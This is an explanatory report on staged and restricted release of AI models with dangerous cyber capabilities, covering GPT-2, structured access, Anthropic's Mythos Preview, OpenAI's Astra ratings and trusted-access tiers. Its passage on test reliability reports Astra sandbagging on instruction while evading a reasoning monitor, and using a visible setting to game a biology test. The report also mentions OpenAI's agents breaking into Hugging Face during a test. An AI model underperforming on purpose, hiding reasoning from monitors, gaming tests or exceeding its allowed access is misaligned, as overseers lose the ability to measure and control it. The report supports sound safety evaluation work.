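# Staged release of AI models with dangerous capabilities: who gets early access, how it leaks, and how labs judge whether it contains misuse

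## What is a staged release, and what is it supposed to prevent?

In a staged release, an AI developer gives a model to a limited group first and widens access later. The final step is usually general availability, where any paying or registered customer can use the model without individual approval. AI companies now do this with some models that have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. The best-known recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

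The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a typical sequence in which a few outside users or research partners get access first, under strict monitoring agreements. Verified business customers with specific uses might follow, then researchers with suitable credentials, and eventually the public. What the developer learns about use and misuse at each step should inform the next.

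Capability gating is a related practice that a company can combine with staged release. It makes access to a model's dangerous abilities depend on who the user is and which safeguards are in place. (Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or banning accounts.) One of the Forum's examples is a medical researcher who, after verification, gets a version that talks more freely about pathogens, for vaccine work. Unlike a stage, which ends when the next one begins, this kind of restriction can last indefinitely. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three settings, "Promote Access", "Manage Access" and "Deny by Default", which developers choose between partly based on how capable the model is. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*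 says that even under the strictest setting, developers should try to favor the people who defend computer systems.

### Hosted models and released weights

A lab's control over a released model depends on where the model runs. With hosted access, it runs on computers that the lab or its cloud partner controls. Users send requests and get answers back, and the lab can log the traffic and cut anyone off. The alternative is to publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab and retrain it. The Forum warns that retraining on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training.

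OpenAI gave an example in a comment to a US government agency on open model weights. Working with Microsoft, it had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations, and had disrupted them. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could not have cut off the hackers' access by closing their accounts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, but the narrow point is hard to dispute.

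A hosted first stage offers little protection once the weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later. They leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Flaws, attacks and filters

Most of the recent cases involve cybersecurity, which has its own terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, a login page might accept a password of any length and let an overlong one overwrite memory outside the space reserved for it. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw, such as a script that sends the overlong password needed to take over the server. A patch is a repair for the flaw. Finding vulnerabilities is dual-use work, useful for both protection and attack, because a hospital's security team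 and an extortion gang can type the same question about the same login page.

That makes filtering difficult. A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous, such as a request for working ransomware. The developer can tighten the classifier to give the gang fewer answers, but it will then block more of the hospital's questions too. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by splitting a forbidden request into steps that each look harmless. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior rather than one narrow task.

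### What a limited release can achieve

Developers and their advisers give four reasons for limiting a release. The reasons rest on different assumptions, and a limited release can satisfy one while failing the others.

Tests before launch cover only what the testers thought of, so a small outside group may find problems nobody foresaw while few people can exploit them. For this to work, the group has to use the model in roughly the ways the public later will, and a handful of large software companies may not. Its members must also feel free to report bad news. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, raises the worry that auditors could lose their early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early users. Finally, the lab has to be willing to delay the next stage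 in response to the findings.

A small user base is also easier to monitor. A 2026 forum post, *Proposal*, advocates a standard early-access period for new models. A commenter objected that individuals type the queries, and that organizations often have less control over their own people than they think. The poster replied that a few dozen organizations are still easier to monitor than the entire public. Monitoring fewer users helps only if someone reads the logs and can tell misuse from permitted use, which is hard when the permitted use is hunting for vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that users who handle classified or sensitive material may need access without detailed monitoring, which could leave some of the most privileged users the least monitored.

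In cybersecurity, the main appeal of a staged release is that it gives defenders a head start. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that defenders need one because finding a flaw, writing an exploit and attacking takes less time than finding the same flaw, writing, testing and shipping a patch, and waiting for users to install it. If a lab gives both sides a new model at the same time, both speed up, but the attacker still tends to finish first. If the lab withholds the model from everyone, neither side gets faster. Giving only defenders early access gives them a lead. This result comes from a game-theoretic model that assumes attackers stay one AI model generation behind during the early-access period.

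Security researchers have long created a smaller version of this gap by telling a software maker about a flaw privately and waiting, typically 90 days, before they publish it. Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for that practice to succeed:

- attackers do not already know the flaw;
- the maker patches it before someone else rediscovers it;
- working backwards from a published patch to an exploit takes long enough for users to update.

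For early access to a model to protect people, attackers must lack a comparable model, and defenders must use their access to get patches installed before attackers obtain one. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to a quarantine, which buys time but doesn't cure anyone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) contains a useful test for any lab that claims to be buying time. A reviewer would have to identify the people the restriction delays, the substitutes available to them, and the protections defenders can deploy and when.

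Finally, a limited release can let the developer withdraw the model if problems appear. This requires that the weights never leave the developer's control and that the developer notices problems soon enough for withdrawal to matter. Even then, withdrawal only prevents future use, so users keep any exploits they have already saved.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The term "staged release" became familiar through GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. Citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", OpenAI withheld the trained model and released a much smaller version as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". By May, MIT Technology Review reported, the company was calling this approach "staged release". OpenAI and its partners then looked into misuses including disinformation, extremist propaganda and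 spam.

OpenAI published four sizes of the model over nine months. The version with 124 million parameters, or weights, came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The May release also included text samples from all four models, so that other researchers could start building detectors before the larger ones came out.

Meanwhile four universities and institutes studied the 774-million model and the unreleased full one:

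- Cornell University asked how readily people believe machine-written text. In one group of readers 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out some of the better samples.
- A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and found that it could produce synthetic propaganda for each.
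- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's output after someone had retrained it on a narrow subject.
- The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias.

Readers in Cornell's study gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model in November. Its detection results were a reason to wait. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. OpenAI still released the model, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

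That last finding is weaker than it sounds because the weights were on other people's computers, so OpenAI had no logs to read. It could go only by what came to its attention, and it admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. It also could not take back a version it had released, only delay the next size. GPT-2's staged release therefore helped find problems and gave people working on detection a modest head start, but it did nothing for monitoring and very little for reversibility.

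Others could also get around the delay by building the model themselves. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience in language modeling, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most test sets. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that copying it was not hard. Their training data was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*.

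Copying GPT-2 was not quite trivial, however. Connor Leahy trained a model of the same size on at least as much hardware, then decided against releasing it. He conceded in an *Addendum* that it was a good deal worse than OpenAI's. On one standard test of how well a model predicts text, it scored 43.79 against 18.67 for OpenAI's (lower is better). Small differences in the training setup had greatly affected the result. Details like these can give a staged release some protection, but the protection wears off. Willison (2024) noted that by May 2024 anyone with a rented server could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

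It is hard to say whether the nine months achieved much, because little misuse came to light and we can't know what would have happened with an immediate release in 2019. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic, reflected on the decision five years later. In a passage that Willison highlighted, Clark concluded that someone can be right about what is coming and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

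### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, drew a different lesson. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) classed GPT-2 as "selective disclosure", because OpenAI had decided which files to share and which to keep. Shevlane argued that this works for facts but poorly for know-how, because anyone who knows enough to use a technology can use it however they like. For example, Microsoft's developers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get nothing out of the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it. Recipients can also pass on shared information, and the developer cannot take it back.

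Shevlane's alternative is for developers to let people use a model without giving them its weights. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, partly through the model's training and partly through procedures such as vetting, usage rules and rate limits. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own copy, to escape the use controls. Use controls are fragile without them, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

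Both kinds of control are possible on a user's own machine, for example with license keys or encrypted weights, but Shevlane called that "an uphill struggle" and recommended hosting the model instead. The early example was GPT-3. OpenAI offered it to approved users through an online interface, allowed some uses, banned others and reviewed the rest case by case. The hosted staged releases of 2026 follow the same design but are stricter about who gets access.

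One objection to staged release is that it gives a great deal of power to AI companies, which also have products to sell. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that unrestricted access would not spread power as evenly as people assume. It lets people use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it. The biggest gains may also go to those who already have money, data or legal authority, just as cheap handcuffs mainly help the police. The second argument is a fair corrective, but the first depends on outside bodies taking on the job, and until they do, the companies set the rules.

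### The case that staging is superfluous

In a forum post titled *Staged release*, written no later than June 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that staging the release of a hosted model adds much. He noted that the term had become vague and could mean releasing a weaker version first, releasing to few users first, or switching off certain features at first, such as fine-tuning (further training by the customer). First, he argued, new models were rarely much better than the ones already on the market, so there was no large jump to smooth out. Second, staged release "seems superfluous" if a lab's tests bring out any dangerous capabilities, it leaves a safety margin in case they missed something, its safeguards resist jailbreaks, and it monitors use, because the lab then already knows what the model can do and already stops people from misusing it.

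Stein-Perlman thought no lab was yet doing everything else very well, and he expected staging to matter more once modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. He tentatively asked labs to launch frontier models without offering fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model work through long tasks with tools), or to give fuller access only to trusted users or to few enough users that the lab can monitor them effectively.

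A commenter agreed that a model only slightly more capable than its predecessors does not need a staged release, provided it has no weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would reveal. But staging also means that a company does not publish the weights right away. The commenter thought this was reason enough to demand staging for any model claimed to match or beat the current frontier, especially from companies that skip safety testing.

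The premise about small jumps looks weaker now, at least in cybersecurity. In June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon wrote that frontier AI finds vulnerabilities faster than people can patch them, which is close to the situation for which Stein-Perlman made his exception. The argument about good safeguards is stronger, but it covers only misuse of the lab's own model. Even perfect safeguards would not stop a rival or an open-weights developer from reaching the same capability some months later, and defenders would still want to find and patch their flaws before then. To do that, they would need a version of the model that answers the questions about vulnerabilities that a strict classifier blocks.

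## How does a lab decide that a model is too dangerous for general release?

The largest AI developers have written policies for deciding whether a model is too dangerous for general release. Each policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protections. The developer tests its major new models against these thresholds. But the policies have not always determined whether a model is released. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of a risk for which its policy had no threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public although it had given the model its highest cybersecurity rating.

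### The decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic began a limited release on April 7 for defensive security work under Project Glasswing.

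Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's new hacking skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If this is right, a lab can't avoid this decision by leaving hacking out of the training.

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, on exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. It built the test from vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in the next version. Each model received 50 groups of crashes and a copy of the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. The model had to write an exploit that could read a secret and copy it to another folder. It got five tries per group, earning half a point for partial control and a full point for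 running arbitrary code. When Opus 4.6 first tried to exploit these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times and gained partial control 29 more times. The working exploits amount to a success rate of 72% over 250 tries.

This test was easier than attacking Firefox as people normally use it, because Anthropic ran it without the sandbox, the barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic had also left out the sandbox when it tested Opus 4.6, and noted then that Firefox's other layers of defense would have stopped that model's exploits. Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes relied on the same two bugs, and it exploited four different bugs in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The 181 successes therefore show how reliably the model could pick out a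 weak spot and use it, rather than how many ways it found into Firefox. Outside this test, however, the model wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox.

Anthropic also ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a program that hunts for bugs by feeding software random input. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Anthropic graded the worst crash on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. Those ten takeovers matter more than the rough doubling in crashes, because a crash usually causes some downtime, while full control lets an attacker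 into the system.

Anthropic learned less from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic could run, in all ten attempts at each. A perfect score can't show how much better the model is than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic decided that the test was no longer informative enough. CyberGym was harder. It gives a model a short description of a known vulnerability in real software and has it reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded in 83% of 1,507 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 67%.

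The researchers therefore turned to real software whose flaws were not already known. They put the model in an isolated container with a program's source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This may be the most worrying result for a release decision, because it suggests that the model can substitute for expertise that most would-be attackers lack.

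Outsiders could check little of this in April. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could not describe the rest without helping attackers. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings so readers can later confirm that it had made those findings by then. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

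Outside partners tested an early version of the model and also found limits. The model was the first to complete one of their private simulated networks from start to finish, and it carried out an attack on a simulated corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed on a simulation of industrial control equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic concluded that the model could, on its own, attack at least small company networks with weak security and no active defenders.

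Anthropic explained its decision by citing these findings together, not any score that the model had passed. Carlini and colleagues expected powerful models to give defenders the advantage in the long run, but thought attackers could gain it in the short term if labs released them carelessly.

Anthropic's decision also depended on its safeguards, which were still in development. For general releases of models this good at hacking, the company planned to block clearly malicious requests and, in many or most cases, requests for exploits. It monitored such requests from the selected partners but did not block them, so that defenders could make full use of the model. In limiting the release, Anthropic was therefore both judging the model's danger and choosing who would get it without the blocks.

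### A policy that did not cover the risk

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", which affects how much outsiders can rely on such policies. The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Mythos Preview was the first model whose system card followed the policy's third version, adopted in February 2026.

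Under earlier versions, Anthropic decided for each model which "AI Safety Level", a fixed set of protections, it required. Under version 3 it still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic must explain how that changes the assessment. For Mythos Preview it went through four dangers:

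- **Known chemical or biological weapons.** The model might significantly help people with basic technical training to make them. Anthropic found it hard to be sure, applied strong classifiers as it had with earlier models, and called the remaining risk very low but not negligible.
- **New chemical or biological weapons.** The model might help expert teams make weapons with the potential for far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic judged that it fell short of this, and that the risk would stay low even with general availability.
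- **Sabotage by the model itself.** Anthropic rated this risk very low, but higher than for previous models.
- **Automated research.** The threshold for AI research is compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

It concluded overall that catastrophic risks remained low. The list doesn't include attacks by people who use the model to hack, so Anthropic assessed them in a separate chapter and made its decision about them separately.

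The policy's definition of catastrophe may explain the gap. It refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. A wave of ransomware in hospitals could be terrible without reaching that level. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a much lower bar that a cyberattack could plausibly reach, which includes more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. But a lab can set a high bar and still include hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and cybersecurity is one of its three main categories.

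The obvious criticism is that Anthropic's policy failed at its main purpose, because it did not require the company to hold back a model that the company thought unsafe to offer to everyone. If a competitor had been about to launch something similar, for example, Anthropic could have released the model generally without breaking the policy. It has the same freedom when it considers lifting a restriction.

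The opposite reading is that the policy sets a minimum, covering the worst outcomes and leaving Anthropic free to be more careful about others. It was more careful here, even though that delayed general sales of its strongest model. Anthropic had also adopted version 3 of the policy in the same month that its staff started using Mythos Preview, before it knew what the model could do. A numerical limit written then could easily have been wrong. For instance, a limit based on Cybench would have been of little use by April.

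This defense works for the decision, which looks sensible, but less well for the policy. People outside a lab want a published policy so they can predict what the lab will do when it has strong reasons not to be cautious, and they could not use this one to do that for cybersecurity. A threshold also doesn't have to be a benchmark score, since OpenAI's thresholds describe what an attacker could do with the model.

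### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if, with no human help, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits of every severity. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

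OpenAI can still release a model with either rating, but it commits to putting strong safeguards in place before releasing a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

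OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It gave GPT-5.4 the same rating by the same logic. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each test. A model has to do very well on all three tests to count as High, but doing well doesn't prove that it is. GPT-5.4 passed every threshold, so OpenAI could not rule out a High rating and applied it.

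The tests were easier than real attacks. GPT-5.4 completed 11 of 15 scenarios on simulated networks, but the networks lacked the clutter of real ones and had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. It failed a scenario that required it to evade detection software. *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, describes the "High" label as "a conservative deployment posture". That is a reasonable way to use a threshold, because the lab has to act unless it can show that the model is safe. But the label conveys little about how dangerous a model is, since OpenAI also gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and stronger model.

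### How Astra became Critical

Astra was the first model to go beyond High. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. On September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the definition of Critical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test with 20 vulnerabilities made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it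 also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both well defended. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, although the experts later noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

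Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published examples of complete break-ins cover only one browser and one operating system, so on a strict reading the case that Astra meets it is incomplete. OpenAI was probably right not to wait for more examples, because each would be another working attack on software that people depend on.

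It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security such a model requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, had pointed out that this part was unfinished. OpenAI had to work out the requirements when Astra, already in development, approached the Critical level. On August 7 it paused only activities that did not meet its new security controls.

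OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, though this was after its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller ones continued, and that it would revise the framework. It restarted a large run on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating. Whether this counts as a halt depends on when the new controls became the missing standard, which OpenAI itself decided.

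OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3 and restricted only its advanced cyber functions. OpenAI found that the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that involve writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and that Astra completed 92% with the permissions of Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue is part of OpenAI's trusted access program, a standing scheme that gives verified users a model with fewer restrictions.

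Even Daybreak Blue users had to wait at first, while a small group of testers tried the advanced functions. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work.

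Anthropic and OpenAI had reached similar conclusions about what their models could do, but Anthropic withheld a whole model while OpenAI withheld only some of Astra's functions. They differed mainly in how confident they were in their safeguards. In April, Anthropic was still building refusals and classifiers for its next models, while in September OpenAI believed its own could keep the public away from Astra's most dangerous skills. A capability rating alone therefore doesn't determine how widely a lab will release a model.

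Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly to OpenAI's. Its third version, published in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. The levels cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The company sets an alert threshold below each level to give itself time to prepare. Before it launches a model that has reached one of the levels, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the countermeasures have made the risk acceptable.

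### How far the tests can be trusted

These policies depend on the tests behind them, and the labs acknowledge that those tests quickly become too easy. Mythos Preview reached the top of nearly all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. OpenAI relied on capture-the-flag challenges and a set of web vulnerabilities to rate GPT-5.4, but retired both before it rated Astra because its models had become too good at them. A saturated test can still show that a model is dangerous, but not how much more dangerous the next one is, which a lab needs to know when deciding whether last year's safeguards are still adequate.

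Having a model look for unknown flaws in real software solves part of this problem, and the model can't have memorized an answer that nobody knew. But the work is slow and needs experts, so a lab may have only a few impressive cases instead of a success rate. Outsiders also have to rely more on the lab's claims, at least until someone has patched the flaws.

Errors in the tests are another problem. Anthropic discovered that it had marked some correct Cybench solutions as wrong, so its scores on that test may not match those it published earlier. More seriously, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and it was not confident that it had found them all. OpenAI found that the public grading software for one of its cyber tests could not reliably tell which flaw a model had triggered. In a biology test,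 some versions of Astra worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting that OpenAI had left visible. That mistake would overstate a model's capabilities, which is safer than understating them. Both labs warn that their tests generally understate capabilities, because more time or better tools might bring out abilities that the testers missed.

A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would sandbag unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch a model that did.

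As the tests lose their value, the decision depends more on judgment, as Anthropic admits. Its threshold for automated research is an example. A model would cross it if AI had doubled the pace at which the company's models improve. Anthropic found that the pace had recently risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it divided the timeline. It concluded that human researchers were responsible for the gains it could identify, mainly because the people involved said so in interviews. It gave outside reviewers some further details that it considered too sensitive to publish.

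Labs also use judgment in interpreting their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to a model that can "significantly help" dangerous groups. The company acknowledged that a very literal reading would already cover Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make almost any team more productive. It had in mind something more like constant access to a world-leading expert, judged the model by that standard, and said it would probably rewrite the policy to match. The narrower reading is sensible, but someone who knew only the published wording could have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

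## Who is let in first, and what holds them to the terms?

A lab that restricts a model still has to choose who can use it. Anthropic started in April 2026 with organizations whose software huge numbers of people depend on. OpenAI had started two months earlier with security workers who could prove their identity. The two systems have since grown more alike, and both now have tiers and an application process. Neither company can easily tell whether a user has permission to attack the system they are asking about, so both rely heavily on users' promises.

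### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. Nolan's news report *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) counted the named companies plus roughly 40 more, while Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the total at about 40. Anthropic later spoke of roughly 50 initial partners, which fits Nolan's count, so Axios probably left out the launch partners.

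Anthropic promised these members up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview period, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. The credits mattered because searching one large program thoroughly can cost thousands of dollars.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a group with many more members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organizations use. Anthropic chose members mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to get the most protection from a short list, but Anthropic made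 the estimates itself, and an outsider could not have used the criterion to predict who would get in.

Every new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The June announcement did not specify them, but Anthropic has since published rules for the top tier of a larger program that it is moving Glasswing's members into. An organization in that tier has to confirm that it runs background checks, controls and monitors the devices people use, limits outgoing network connections, and uses logins that a fake website can't capture.

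Glasswing had roughly 200 partners after its June expansion (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic and the US government were still adding members in August, so the number is probably higher now.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" doesn't reveal its purpose, so OpenAI looked at the user as well as the request. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would get fewer refusals. Researchers and teams who needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only program.

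In April OpenAI set out to expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyze programs without their source code. At first, only vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers got that model. Axios reported that US government agencies did not have access at launch, but OpenAI later said it had given the model to the US and British government institutes that test AI models.

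By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how each one handles the same task. A user asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in a web framework, to check that a fix has worked. The standard GPT-5.5 either blocks the request or offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether the installed version is affected. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable practice server to run it on. When the user then asks to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to help check systems the user owns, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, builds the attack.

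In the published example, the user gives the website's address but no proof of permission to test it. OpenAI relies on vetting the user beforehand, monitoring, and limiting what the user is approved to do. It also says that it meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers on August 10. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, provides general models with looser cyber safeguards. Daybreak Red provides models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. The conditions for both include identity and account checks, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal declarations by the user.

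OpenAI's own figures suggest that the difference was very large. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of security requests, the same model under Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The set probably consisted of the riskier requests that Red is for. TechRadar describes them as ordinary requests from defenders, but if they were, Blue would be nearly useless to the people OpenAI recommends it to. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says Blue removes Sol's "system-level cyber guardrails", but removing filters outside the model would not undo refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model itself.

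In September, Blue permissions had a different effect with GPT-6 Astra, letting the model complete most of OpenAI's exploit-writing tasks. OpenAI had tested Sol with different requests, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a tier's name is a poor guide to what its members can do, because that also depends on the model.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program alongside Glasswing, for security professionals whose work its filters were blocking. Until October, the program loosened safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models, while the stronger Mythos models were reserved for Glasswing.

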